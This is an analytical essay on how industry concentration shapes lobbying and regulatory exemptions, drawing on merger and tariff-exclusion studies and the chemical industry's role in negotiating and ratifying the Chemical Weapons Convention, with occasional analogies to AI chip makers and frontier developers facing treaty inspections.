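Concentrated industries differ from dispersed ones in many ways besides the number of firms, so researchers can learn little about the effects of concentration by simply comparing the two. Mergers are more useful to study because each one reduces the number of firms on a known date. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses data from 1999 to 2017 on more than 15,000 companies that publish accounts in the United States.

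A merged company will probably spend more on lobbying than either of the original companies did, just because it is bigger. To avoid counting this as an effect of concentration, the economists treated companies that would eventually merge as one group from the start of the data and added up their lobbying. If company A spends 100 a year and company B spends 50, the merger has raised lobbying only if the combined company spends more than 150. Most of the roughly 12,000 groups contained a single company that never merged with another in the sample. The economists also controlled for each group's total revenue.

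They estimated the effect in two ways. The first, a panel event study, compares a group's spending before and after a merger with the spending of groups that did not merge at that time. It controls for permanent differences between groups, changes that affected everyone in a given half-year, and trends within each industry. It assumes that, apart from these, nothing else that affects lobbying happened at the same time as the merger. That could easily be false, since cheap foreign competition, for instance, might push two firms both to merge and to ask the government for help.

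The second method, a differential-exposure design, is meant to avoid this problem. Mergers come in waves, and a wave in one industry affects a company more if it earns most of its revenue there. The economists used each group's initial mix of industries and the timing of the waves to predict how many mergers it would go through, then tested whether the predicted mergers led to more lobbying. A company's own political plans are unlikely to cause a wave across a whole industry. But Cowgill and colleagues list regulatory changes among the causes of merger waves, and those changes could also lead firms to lobby.

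The table gives the estimated effect of one merger, with half-yearly dollar amounts converted to annual ones. The ranges come from running each method with fewer and with more control variables.

| Outcome | Panel event study | Differential-exposure design |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying by the merging firms | up $138,000 to $149,000 a year | up $284,000 to $359,000 a year |
| Campaign contributions by the merging firms | up $8,000 to $9,000 a year, weak evidence | up $19,000 to $22,000 a year, weak evidence |
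| Chance of starting an in-house lobbying team | up 1.5 percentage points | up 6.7 to 7.3 percentage points |
| Lobbying by the industry's trade associations | up $309,000 to $417,000 a year | not estimated |
| Lobbying by all listed firms in the industry | up $200,000 to $445,000 a year, lower figure not significant | not estimated |

Across the two methods, merging firms' lobbying rose by about 15 to 35 per cent of their average lobbying spending. The exposure design probably gives higher figures because the firms whose mergers it can predict tend to be large, and large firms respond more. In the event study, the rise was about $132,000 a year for groups with above-median revenue and a statistically insignificant $32,000 for the rest. The rise was also larger when the merging firms came from the same industry, as expected if weaker competition is the cause.

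Campaign contributions did not clearly rise. They go through political action committees (PACs), company-sponsored funds that collect donations from managers and other employees. In the event study, the increase was weakly statistically significant in one of the two versions and not significant in the other.

The trade-association figures are harder to believe. They imply that one merger raises spending by the industry's associations by more than twice as much as it raises spending by the merging firms. The estimates come from only 60 industries and can't be checked with the exposure design, which compares firms that operate in several industries. Something that encouraged mergers in an industry may also have led its associations to spend more. Still, the figures don't support the idea that associations weaken as an industry consolidates.

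The evidence gave little support to two other explanations for the main result. Firms might lobby to get the merger itself approved, but there was little sign of extra spending in the six months beforehand. A larger company might also attract political attacks and lobby in self-defence, but the economists found no increase after mergers in a measure of how much time companies spend discussing political risk on earnings calls with investors.

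Lobbying also tends to last. Only 16 per cent of the groups lobbied at any time in the 19 years, but those that set up an in-house team went on to lobby in 87 per cent of the remaining half-years. If an industry hires lobbyists to fight over a treaty, most of them will probably still be there when officials write the rules to implement it.

### Why a merger could also reduce lobbying

Cowgill and colleagues explain the increase with a model that does not depend on Olson's free-rider problem. Two firms sell the same product, and a regulator can raise demand for it by an amount *R*, for example by taxing a substitute. Each firm's profit is (*A* + *R* − 1)²/9, where *A* is the size of the market and 1 is the cost of making a unit. If the firms merge, their profit is (*A* + *R* − 1)²/4, which is more than their combined profit before the merger because they no longer compete with each other.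 An increase in *R* is therefore worth more to the merged company than to the two separate firms combined.

In the model, firms that lobby must compensate the regulator for adopting a policy it considers bad. This costs *wR*²/2, where *w* measures how strongly the regulator objects. With illustrative values of *A* = 2 and *w* = 1, the two firms obtain *R* = 0.8 and pay 0.32 between them, while the merged company obtains *R* = 1 and pays 0.5, or 56 per cent more. If lobbying also has a fixed set-up cost, a merged company will pay it in some markets where neither firm would have done so alone.

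A merger can instead reduce lobbying if the firms want different rules. When a market leader lobbies for a regulation and its challenger lobbies against it, a merger ends their disagreement, and they can spend less on lobbying. Inspections could divide firms in this way, because a rule that applied only to the largest developers would burden the leader and help the firms just below the threshold.

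The model's main mechanism also may not apply to inspections. A 24-hour visit costs a plant about the same whether it is running at full or half capacity. Competition doesn't erode a saving on a fixed cost, so in the model a merger would not make that saving more valuable. A merged company would have more reason to resist inspections if they added a cost to every unit sold, because that cost would enter the profit formula in the same place as *R*, with the opposite sign.

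The data can't settle this, because the study does not break lobbying down by the policy at stake. It also measures the effect of one merger at a time, and adding up such effects to compare an industry of 180 large producers with one of five would be a stretch. The statistics don't all agree, either. Cowgill and colleagues cite a descriptive study by Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani (2023), which found no strong relationship between an industry's concentration and the concentration of its lobbying spending. Cowgill and colleagues call their own results "far from conclusive".

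### Alone or through an association

Who pays for an industry's lobbying matters more for the form of exemptions than how much the industry spends. Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, studied who paid for American lobbying on trade policy. They matched 3,448 companies and associations that paid for lobbying to their industries, then calculated the share of each industry's spending from 1999 to 2001 that came from individual firms rather than trade associations.

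Most industries lobbied mainly through individual firms or mainly through associations. Depending on the sample, individual firms did more than 90 per cent of the lobbying in 40 to 55 per cent of industries, and associations did more than 90 per cent in another 15 to 20 per cent. Where the four largest firms produced a greater share of output, individual firms did more of the lobbying. This held after accounting for how similar the industry's products were and how much capital it used.

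Olson's argument might suggest the opposite, since free-riding should make associations weakest in industries with many competitors. Bombardini and Trebbi's explanation is that lobbying alone for a tariff is worthwhile only if customers can't easily switch. A firm that gets a tariff on the foreign version of its own product can raise its price, but it will then lose customers to any domestic firm that makes something almost identical. A firm with such a competitor would prefer a tariff that covers the whole industry, even though it has to share the benefit and put up with free-riders. A firm with a distinctive product can keep the gain from its own tariff.

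The estimated effect of similarity depends on the scale used. The statistical method estimates an underlying tendency to lobby alone, which can go below 0 or above 100 per cent even though the actual share can't. On that scale, industries whose products were hard to substitute scored 18 to 28 points higher than the others, but the difference in the observed share was only about 4 to 6 points.

In an earlier version of their work, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries that lobbied through associations had higher tariff protection than those whose firms mostly lobbied separately. They did not establish why, but the finding is a reason for caution about assuming that a few large companies with their own lobbyists will get better terms than a well-run association.

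Kim (2017) found in *Political Cleavages within Industry* that much of the variation in American tariff rates is between products of the same industry, so explanations that treat each industry as a single interest miss much of it. In Kim's theory, an exporter whose product has no close equivalent gets most of the benefit when a foreign market opens to it, so it faces no collective-action problem, and domestic producers have less to fear from imports that don't replace their own goods.

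Neither explanation requires a concentrated industry. The small custom-chemicals makers that the CWC affected probably had distinctive products, but few could have afforded a permanent lobbyist in Washington. AI chip designers and frontier developers have both distinctive products and money, so based on these studies, we would expect them to lobby mainly on their own.

This prediction might not hold for inspections, because a tariff helps a firm by letting it charge more, while an exemption from inspection lowers its costs. If those costs rise with output, an exemption is most valuable where customers switch easily, since the exempt firm can undercut its competitors. By that reasoning, makers of interchangeable bulk chemicals would have wanted private exemptions more than Nvidia would. The finding about concentration may still apply, but for different reasons from those in the tariff model.

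Bombardini and Trebbi's finding and the rise in association spending after mergers can both be true. Bombardini and Trebbi measured the share of lobbying that goes through associations, while Cowgill and colleagues measured dollars, and an association's budget can grow while its share falls. Cowgill and colleagues consider it an open question whether consolidation makes firms rely less on associations. Lobbying reports don't show how much each company gives to its association, so if a dominant firm pays for most of an association's work, that work appears in these data as collective action.

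### Who got exemptions from tariffs

The best evidence on exemptions comes from the tariffs that the first Trump administration began imposing on Chinese goods in July 2018. A company could ask the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to exclude a particular product. The office was supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. Companies had filed 52,747 requests by the end of January 2020.

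Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, analysed the 7,015 requests from publicly traded firms for which they had complete data. The office approved 14.6 per cent of them. They used contributions and lobbying from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew what the tariffs would be, to reduce the chance that firms had donated to win exemptions.

They measure each kind of spending relative to the firm's assets and report that a one-standard-deviation increase in contributions to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying raised it by 2.15 points, while one in contributions to Democrats, who did not control the executive branch, lowered it by 3.40 points. Firms whose lobbyists had worked for the Trump administration, or later did, were also more likely to succeed.

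The lobbying result is the least secure of these. It lost statistical significance when the researchers compared firms within the same state, or controlled for a firm's exposure to political risk or its number of employees. The results for contributions held up in these tests. Fotak and colleagues see the contribution results as evidence that politicians were trading favours, since a firm that had only given officials useful information should not do worse after donating to the other party.

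The official criteria still mattered far more than political spending. The Chinese government's "Made in China 2025" plan covered 39 per cent of the requests in the sample, and the office almost never approved these, which implies an approval rate of about 24 per cent for the rest. Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending produced a net 94 extra approvals out of about 1,020. This figure understates the distortion, because it subtracts the approvals that some firms lost by donating to Democrats from those that others gained. Even so, most successful firms would probably have succeeded without political spending, and whether a product fell under the Chinese plan affected many more companies than political spending did.

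One exception was Meco, a maker of grills and furniture in Tennessee, which spent $40,000 on lobbying about trade and won several exemptions for parts that came under the Chinese plan. One case can't show that the lobbying won the exemptions, but the potential gain was far larger than the spending. Share prices suggest that an approval added about $51 million to the value of the median firm. If so, raising the chance of approval for a single request by 2.15 percentage points was worth about $1.1 million, and the average firm in the sample made 19 requests.

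These were legally category exemptions, because each approval applied to a product and benefited every company that imported it, including competitors that had not asked. But one company wrote each request and chose the product, and the narrower the product, the fewer competitors would share the benefit. A treaty could produce similar exemptions, formally open to all but shaped by one firm, if it let individual firms propose the wording.

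### When competitors can object

Congress has also suspended tariffs on particular products at the request of individual firms. Opponents have more power under this procedure because the bills need unanimous consent, so a single member can stop one. In *Protection for Free*, Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013) studied suspensions from 1999 to 2006, when members introduced more than 1,400 such bills. According to Fotak and colleagues' summary, a suspension was less likely to pass if other firms objected, and lobbying money made little or no difference.

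Fotak and colleagues also studied exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. The Department of Commerce handled the requests, publishing each one and inviting comments, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Among 14,671 requests from publicly traded firms, neither contributions nor lobbying predicted approval, but the number of objections and the availability of American substitutes did.

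This suggests that outside oversight can prevent favouritism, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of oversight. The Department of Commerce approved almost 89 per cent of these requests, so political connections could have changed far fewer decisions. The two programmes also involved different goods and different officials. A better test would apply both procedures to similar requests.

The cases suggest one way concentration might limit firm-specific carve-outs. Five large firms would probably notice if one of them got a special term, just as they would probably notice if one stopped filing declarations, and they have the staff to object. Objections help only if officials have to take them seriously, and the USTR's process had little outside oversight to make sure of that. They also help only if the five firms don't agree to let one another's exemptions pass.

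None of these tariff studies tests whether a firm's market share affects its chance of an exemption. Fotak and colleagues measured political spending relative to assets. Their sample covers only one administration and leaves out private companies, which include most small importers. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they said they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions the Biden administration had processed.

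The tariffs were also a decision that one government could make and change by itself. If the USTR excused a favoured importer, the main cost was lost revenue, and no foreign government had given anything in return for the tariff. A government that excused a favoured company from treaty inspections would be breaking a promise to other countries, which could protest or exempt companies of their own. The government would have more freedom over matters that the treaty leaves to national law, such as how to collect declarations or penalise late ones, and political connections of the kind Fotak and colleagues found would be most likely to matter there.

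## How the chemical industry bargained over the Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the tariffs, the CWC was negotiated by some 40 governments over about two decades. It would regulate an industry with tens of thousands of plants. If scattered industries bargain weakly, chemical companies should have had little influence over the treaty's inspection rules.

### From fighting a ban to supporting one

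The industry's first campaign over chemical weapons opposed a ban on their use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, companies that had made such weapons during the First World War lobbied successfully against Senate ratification, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. Only part of the industry had made the weapons, so these companies look like one of Olson's small groups.

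Chemical companies were close to the military again during the Cold War. They funded the Armed Forces Chemical Association, a group of officers and industry executives that lobbied alongside the Army Chemical Corps. According to HuffPost UK's *What Happened to the US Army's Chemical Weapons?*, which summarises research by Karen Winzoski, this lobbying helped raise the Pentagon's yearly spending on chemical and biological warfare research from $35 million in 1959 to $158 million in 1964. Total defence spending rose by only about a third in those years. In 1962 the Pentagon hired ten chemical manufacturers to develop defoliants such as Agent Orange, which American forces sprayed over Vietnam.

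Agent Orange contained a toxic dioxin, and seven manufacturers paid to settle legal claims over it. Monsanto's share was 46 per cent, or about $83 million. *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Winzoski, 2011) argues that the Agent Orange scandal and other high-profile incidents in the 1970s and 1980s turned the industry against chemical weapons. Companies began refusing to help make binary weapons, which carry two less dangerous chemicals that combine to form a nerve agent on the way to the target. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell the Army one of the ingredients, thionyl dichloride, and the government failed to force a sale.

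A few weeks later the United States offered to halt production of binary weapons. The government may not have wanted the programme much by then, since it had never tried to buy the ingredient abroad and was already negotiating with the Soviet Union over chemical weapons. The offer therefore doesn't clearly show that a company vetoed the programme.

### Ten executives for an industry of 20,000 plants

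The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) began supporting a global ban in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. American companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. Supporting a ban would be good for their public image, and opposing one would be very bad for it. The CMA also expected a better treaty if it helped draft it than if it waited for governments to present a finished text. This last reason suggests the association did not think it could stop the treaty, or did not think the attempt would be worth the damage.

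In October 1987 the board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) formally committed the industry to working for the treaty. The association also set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from 10 major companies, which met regularly with American officials to discuss unresolved issues in the talks. Hardin's correction of Olson suggested that a scattered industry could organise with very few participants. In this case, a small group of executives could represent an industry with 20,000 plants because the CMA's members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity.

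The companies also had information the diplomats needed. Few diplomats knew what an inspector would see in a chemical plant, or which records would reveal that someone had diverted a chemical. *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2012) describes how Pugwash, an international movement of scientists and officials who discuss weapons, organised workshops on chemical disarmament from 1974. Negotiators and experts visited plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden in the late 1970s, and in the Netherlands, East Germany and elsewhere during the 1980s. They could discuss problems there that were not yet ready for formal negotiation. Trapp, who later worked for the OPCW, thinks these meetings ensured the treaty took account of the industry's views.

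A company that accepted inspections would be at a disadvantage if its foreign competitors escaped them, and national associations could not solve this problem by lobbying at home. The major producers had also disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be. They dealt with these issues in September 1989 at the Government-Industry Conference Against Chemical Weapons, which Australia hosted in Canberra. About 400 delegates came from more than 60 countries, and the companies represented there had about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity.

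The trade associations of the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia jointly pledged to work with governments for a global ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that the American, European, Japanese and Australian industries had negotiated for months beforehand. The last obstacle was winning over developing countries, which feared that a ban would hold back their economies. Australia's chief industry delegate called the statement the first that the global chemical industry had ever made on any subject. It committed the industry to little, however, because it supported a treaty without settling how inspectors would behave in factories.

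A forum that grew out of the conference did that work, meeting regularly in Geneva. Its six member associations were the CMA and its counterparts in Western Europe, Britain, Japan, Canada and Australia. No association from a developing country took part. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the forum's participation led to several provisions that limit how intrusive inspections can be and protect business secrets. It also concluded that industry experts helped shape the procedures for commercial plants. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's work group, said that the industry had been able "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

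Carpenter's expectations changed during the talks. In January 1989 he told a scientific meeting that a good treaty would mean significant losses of information that companies considered confidential. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the transcript of a hearing on the treaty's effects on business, an opponent of the treaty reads this remark to the CMA's president, Frederick Webber. Webber replied that the industry had since got the protections it needed, including a right to negotiate agreements for plants facing routine inspections and personal liability for inspectors who leaked secrets. Webber wanted senators to ratify the treaty, so he had reason to sound satisfied. Still, the association is unlikely to have promoted the treaty so strongly if it had expected the losses Carpenter described.

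Governments had their own reasons to limit inspections. American negotiators often talked about industry's trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting military and intelligence secrets was a much greater problem in the talks. The United States at first demanded challenge inspections anywhere and at any time. It gave this up in favour of a British proposal for managed access, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America* (Rebarber 1994), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Chemical companies also benefited from managed access, but their lobbyists don't deserve most of the credit for it.

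### Trying out inspections in real plants

The industry tested the proposed rules before it endorsed them. In *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*, Remillard (1997) reports a speech by the president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), who described practice runs of the record-keeping requirements and seven full trial inspections. He said there was no sign from these tests that the treaty would place extensive burdens on the industry, and he was confident that it would protect business secrets.

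The US government's own trials were less reassuring. Kathleen Bailey, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, described them at the 1997 hearing. In one, scientists collected soil and water a few feet or metres from buildings where a contractor made rocket propellant, and could identify certain key ingredients of some classified formulas. In another, at an industrial chemical plant, they could detect a batch of one chemical at least three weeks after production ended. At a second plant, samples from outside the buildings revealed the product and some details of the process, including reducing agents and intermediate chemicals.

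These results do not contradict the CMA's, because the association wanted to know what inspections would cost a company if inspectors followed the rules. Bailey worried about an inspector who broke them, perhaps by taking air samples with a device disguised as a ballpoint pen. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee commercial inspections, answered that American escorts had procedures to ensure that testing equipment gave inspectors only appropriate information. Those procedures would not stop an inspector from secretly taking a sample home. But Bailey did not show that the exposed information was worth much to a competitor. Seven trials are also too few to support many conclusions about an industry as varied as chemicals, especially about the custom producers whose processes are their main asset.

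Practice inspections probably helped the large companies in negotiations. An executive who had hosted one could tell a diplomat exactly which request had caused trouble and suggest a substitute. A firm with 80 employees was unlikely to volunteer to host one, but it would benefit from any better procedure that a large company won, which is the kind of free-riding Olson described.

### Asking for more plants to inspect

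In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts proposed that the treaty should cover many more plants. Until then, negotiators had concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations wanted random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, wherever it was. Their support depended on procedures that would let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

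It seems strange for an industry to ask for wider inspections, but large producers had a good reason to do so. Suppose that inspectors make 100 random visits a year to 500 plants, and that one company owns 20 of those plants. It can expect four visits a year. If the rules expand to cover 5,000 plants, 50 of which belong to the company, it can expect only one. It has to file more declarations, but it receives fewer inspectors. The owner of a single plant that the narrow rules left out would now have to file a declaration and could expect a visit about once in 50 years. (These numbers are invented, and the company gains only if the number of inspections does not grow along with the number of plants.)

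The associations said wider coverage would spread the burden more fairly between countries and deter governments from making weapons in ordinary chemical plants. Deterrence was a serious security argument, since a government that wanted to cheat would have little reason to use a plant that inspectors already visited. Within the United States, the proposal would also have moved some of the burden from large producers to smaller ones. There is no sign that the CMA intended this, but smaller firms had good reason to want their own representatives involved.

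The American government favoured the proposal until officials realised that it could open some highly sensitive military sites to routine international inspections, because those sites made or stored chemicals that the treaty controlled. American negotiators then narrowed the definition of a covered plant to exclude them. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition because they feared for their young chemical industries. The final treaty covered many more plants than earlier drafts, including those in the residual class for other organic chemicals, but fewer than the industry had proposed.

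The associations changed the negotiators' positions considerably. They failed on some points because governments had secrets of their own to protect, and having most of the world's capacity behind the proposal did not help with that. A more concentrated industry might not have tried to widen the rules at all. The five companies that own most AI compute would gain much less from doing so, because the newly covered owners would hold too little compute to attract many of the inspections.

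### The Senate fight of 1997

The treaty was to take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had ratified it. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was its leading opponent and held the hearing on business two weeks before that date. Opponents thought the treaty would fail at its main purpose. Steve Forbes, the publisher and former presidential candidate, told the committee that anyone could make chemical weapons in a basement or a bathtub, so no inspectorate could verify a ban. Opponents also expected countries such as North Korea to stay out, and Americans to spend less on defending themselves because they would think the danger had passed.

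They also argued that the treaty would hurt American business. Forbes called it a new tax on as many as 8,000 companies. He said inspections would expose trade secrets to countries such as China and Iran, and quoted a former CIA director who had called the treaty a "godsend" for foreign intelligence services. Kevin Kearns, whose United States Business and Industrial Council represented more than 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, told the committee that an inspection could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000.

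Helms also quoted the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had argued a week earlier that large companies get along well with regulators because they have staff in Washington to deal with them, and that this ability is a barrier to entry for smaller firms. On this view, the CMA's support showed only that the treaty would not hurt the CMA's members and might help them against their competitors. The Office of Technology Assessment had also said that the paperwork would burden small firms more. But the production thresholds exempted the smallest producers, and most companies above the thresholds only had to file a short form, which is a weak barrier to entry.

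The constitutional argument was harder to answer. The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches. If a company refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal warrant, which a judge would grant only if there was evidence of a probable crime. According to Forbes and Bailey, the country requesting the inspection did not have to supply such evidence. Without it, the United States would have to violate either the treaty or the Constitution. If it violated the treaty, other countries could cite that as a reason to refuse inspections of their own sites.

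Joe Biden, the senior Democrat on the committee, replied that a requesting country would have to explain its suspicions, that the treaty's executive council could block a baseless request with a three-quarters vote, and that a court would still have to find probable cause. His answer should have reassured companies more than supporters of inspections, since a judge could still stop an inspection that the treaty allowed. Any company could therefore have damaged the regime by going to court, whatever its market share. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1993 that lawsuits could seriously delay the treaty unless Congress dealt with the constitutional questions in its implementing law.

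### What smaller firms stood to lose

Helms said that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. The administration replied in another fact sheet from its working group on the treaty, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. It stood by its estimate of about 2,000 affected companies and added that the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had more than 260 members, typically small businesses, also wanted ratification. The two associations together had at most about 450 members, so even on the administration's estimate, more than three-quarters of the affected companies belonged to neither.

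The companies that inspectors were likely to visit were much better represented, since many of the 140 or so belonged to the CMA. Webber added that a third of his members had sales under $100 million. Most companies outside the associations only had to file the form, so it was not necessarily unfair that they had little say in how inspections would work.

Both sides claimed the support of small business. The National Federation of Independent Business, the best-known small-business lobby, said reports of its opposition were false and the treaty would not affect its members. Kearns thought this irrelevant, because most of those members were businesses unrelated to chemicals, such as luncheonettes and insurance agencies. This is a good point, but several of the companies that the opponents brought forward also had little to fear from routine inspections.

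| Company | What worried it | What the treaty would probably require |
|---|---|---|
| Dixie Chemical: specialty chemicals, about 200 employees | $50,000 per inspection and the loss of its process secrets | An annual declaration and, after three years, a small chance of inspection |
| Spears Manufacturing: plastic pipe fittings, 1,100 employees | Foreign inspectors copying its methods | No declaration or routine inspection |
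| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock: oil refining | Up to $500,000 a year in paperwork at three refineries | Probably very little, since the treaty exempts oil refining |
| Sterling Chemicals: a CMA member | $200,000 to $300,000 to prepare for and manage one inspection | The hearing did not settle this |

Wayne Spears, the owner of Spears Manufacturing, said that he had written more than 10,000 letters against the treaty and would not go ahead with a large expansion while he was unsure what it meant for his company. Biden said afterwards that Spears would not be subject to any routine inspection, though a challenge inspection could in theory reach any site. By Spears's account, then, uncertainty was holding up the expansion, even though routine inspections would not have applied to his company. A large company could have had a lawyer read the treaty or asked the people who had helped to write it.

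Dixie Chemical had a stronger case. Its vice president, Ralph Johnson, supported the treaty's aim and did not think the declaration was unduly burdensome, but he worried that an inspector who watched one of Dixie's reactors could learn its temperature, pressure, catalysts, reaction time and purification method. A specialty producer's methods are often its only advantage. Large companies have much less to lose from an inspection because they mostly make commodity chemicals such as ethylene, for which anyone can license the technology, and they compete on scale, location and the price of raw materials.

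The interests of the CMA's biggest members differed from those of companies like Dixie. Dixie apparently belonged to the CMA, since Webber acknowledged that one of the association's members at the witness table had concerns. Reinsch promised that the Commerce Department would help Dixie write an agreement that kept inspectors away from its sensitive processes. He also noted that plants like Dixie's would face no inspections for the first three years. Biden compared the odds of an inspection after that to winning the lottery. He was exaggerating, but with 20 visits a year among about 1,800 such companies, the risk to any one of them would have been small.

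An association can also hide disagreements within its member companies. On the day of the hearing, the CMA sent the Senate's majority leader a letter of support signed by executives of 40 companies, including Sterling Chemicals. Bailey read out a letter of the same date in which another Sterling executive wrote that giving foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to the company's process data was "not acceptable". Sterling wanted a worldwide ban, and its second letter did not ask the Senate to reject the treaty. Both letters could be sincere, but a senator who saw only the first would have thought that Sterling was satisfied with the inspection rules.

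The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

### Why the companies supported it

Winzoski argues that the industry wanted to repair its public image and would accept costly rules if that protected its long-run profits. The timing fits, because the CMA changed its position a few years after the Vietnam War. The involvement of Agent Orange manufacturers also fits. Monsanto, which paid the largest share of the Agent Orange settlement, supplied the chairman of the CMA's work group, and executives of Monsanto and two other manufacturers, Dow and Hercules, signed the 1997 letter. But most of the companies that signed had not made Agent Orange. Winzoski relied on trade journals, which reliably record what executives said to one another in public but are weak evidence of what they privately expected to gain.

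The companies' concern for their image reduced their bargaining power. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that, because the public strongly favoured a ban, American producers would not openly oppose ratification but would try to protect themselves through the details of the law and procedures. A company that cannot risk being seen to oppose a treaty cannot credibly threaten to oppose it. Concern for its image also gives a company little reason to care about a particular sampling rule, which the public will never hear about. So concern for image can explain why the CMA wanted a treaty, but not why it worked so hard on the text.

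Trade was a more obvious motive by 1997. After three years, treaty members would have to stop trading in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. Senator John Kerry argued that this would let foreign companies take business from American ones if the United States stayed out. According to Biden, the United States had insisted on trade penalties for countries that did not join. In the Nash bargaining model, the American government had helped worsen its own companies' outside option.

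The amount at stake was smaller than the campaign suggested. In 1996 the CMA first estimated it at $600 million a year in exports, but Webber admitted at the hearing that the figure included imports. Helms said that the CMA had also estimated lost sales at $227 million, more than half of it from the pesticide amiton, which American companies sold mostly to countries outside the treaty. Webber did not have the numbers to reply. Even $600 million would have been at most 1 per cent of the industry's exports, which Webber put at more than $60 billion a year. He called the estimate the "tip of the iceberg", but did not say what else the companies would lose.

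The prospect of trade losses also doesn't explain why the CMA first supported a ban, because the association had done so since 1978, long before companies had to worry about trade restrictions in a finished treaty. It better explains why the association lobbied so actively in 1997, when it could have left the work to the administration.

Some opponents suspected that companies wanted to sell dangerous chemicals to hostile governments. Forbes spoke of "blood money", and Webber called such accusations shameful. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment had in fact thought the treaty might eventually loosen controls on exports to other members, which would give the industry a strong incentive to support it. By 1997 Reinsch was promising to keep the existing controls on countries such as Iran and Libya, even if they joined. If companies had once hoped for new markets in those countries, they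 kept supporting the treaty after the government ruled that out.

The CMA supported a ban for 14 years before negotiators finished the text in 1992, so the industry's bargaining does not explain why the treaty took so long. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, argues that political change in the Soviet Union was critical because it eased the mistrust that had held up the talks. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran, and the fear that it would use them in the 1991 Gulf War, added urgency. In May 1991 President George Bush announced that the United States would give up its chemical weapons. The companies controlled none of these events, and without them the industry's forum in Geneva would have had little to do.

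The companies mattered more when legislatures had to approve the result. Trapp thinks that support from industry and civil society was critical to ratification in many countries. In the US Senate, 74 senators supported the treaty and 67 votes were needed if every senator voted, so it would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. The CMA's president said in March 1997 that senators acted surprised when he came to argue for the treaty, which suggests that they expected the industry to oppose it. Nobody can know whether open opposition from the CMA would have changed eight votes, but companies had helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the Geneva Protocol, when far fewer of them had a stake in the outcome.

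## Which exemptions the chemical industry obtained, and who benefited

The special terms in the Chemical Weapons Convention apply to chemicals, quantities and kinds of plant rather than to named companies, and a company benefits if its plants fit the description. Most of these terms cover too many plants to have been written for one firm. A few cover only a handful of plants, and these are where to look for signs that concentrated producers get narrower terms.

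### Who declares and who gets a visit

Thiodiglycol, the ink solvent, is in part B of Schedule 2, where the thresholds are 1 tonne a year for declaration and 10 tonnes a year for inspection, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025). A plant that uses 4 tonnes a year must therefore file a declaration but will not receive routine inspections.

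Under the American rules, a site must declare if it passed the threshold in any of the three previous years or expects to pass it in the next, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023), a notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the treaty's industry rules. But the Schedule 2 threshold applies to each plant on a site, not to the site's total or the company's. Two neighbouring plants that each use 900 kilograms don't have to be declared, although together they use 1.8 tonnes.

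American reporting rules depend on concentration as well as quantity, and they exempt a mixture if thiodiglycol, or any other Schedule 2 part B chemical, makes up less than 30 per cent of it. A firm that buys a thousand tonnes of ink containing 20 per cent thiodiglycol does not have to report the 200 tonnes of thiodiglycol in it. This exemption benefits the many firms that blend or use finished products, most of which have no say in any trade association's treaty work.

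The bureau estimates that American declarations, reports and inspections take 15,815 hours a year in total, about the work of eight full-time employees. Inspections account for 12,117 of those hours and Schedule 2 declarations for only 762. Even at $100 an hour, the total would cost the entire industry about $1.6 million a year. Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, the oil refiner that appeared in the 1997 hearing, had feared spending up to $500,000 a year alone. The bureau's figure excludes any loss of trade secrets, and it is a regulator's estimate of the burden of its own rules, but it would have to be far too low to support the opponents' claims.

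Plants above the inspection threshold are not always inspected, because governments fix the number of industry inspections in the OPCW's annual budget, and they argue about it. The U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *CWC* (2009), a leaked diplomatic cable, describes India, Iran, Pakistan and China insisting that the number for 2010 stay at the previous year's 208. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, counts 200 in 2024. Of the 118 inspections of the residual class of organic chemical plants in 2008, seven were in the United States, according to the U.S. State Department's *CWC* (2009), a cable of instructions to American negotiators. Because of this budget dispute between governments, most plants above the threshold can go many years without a visit, a benefit that companies did not have to bargain for.

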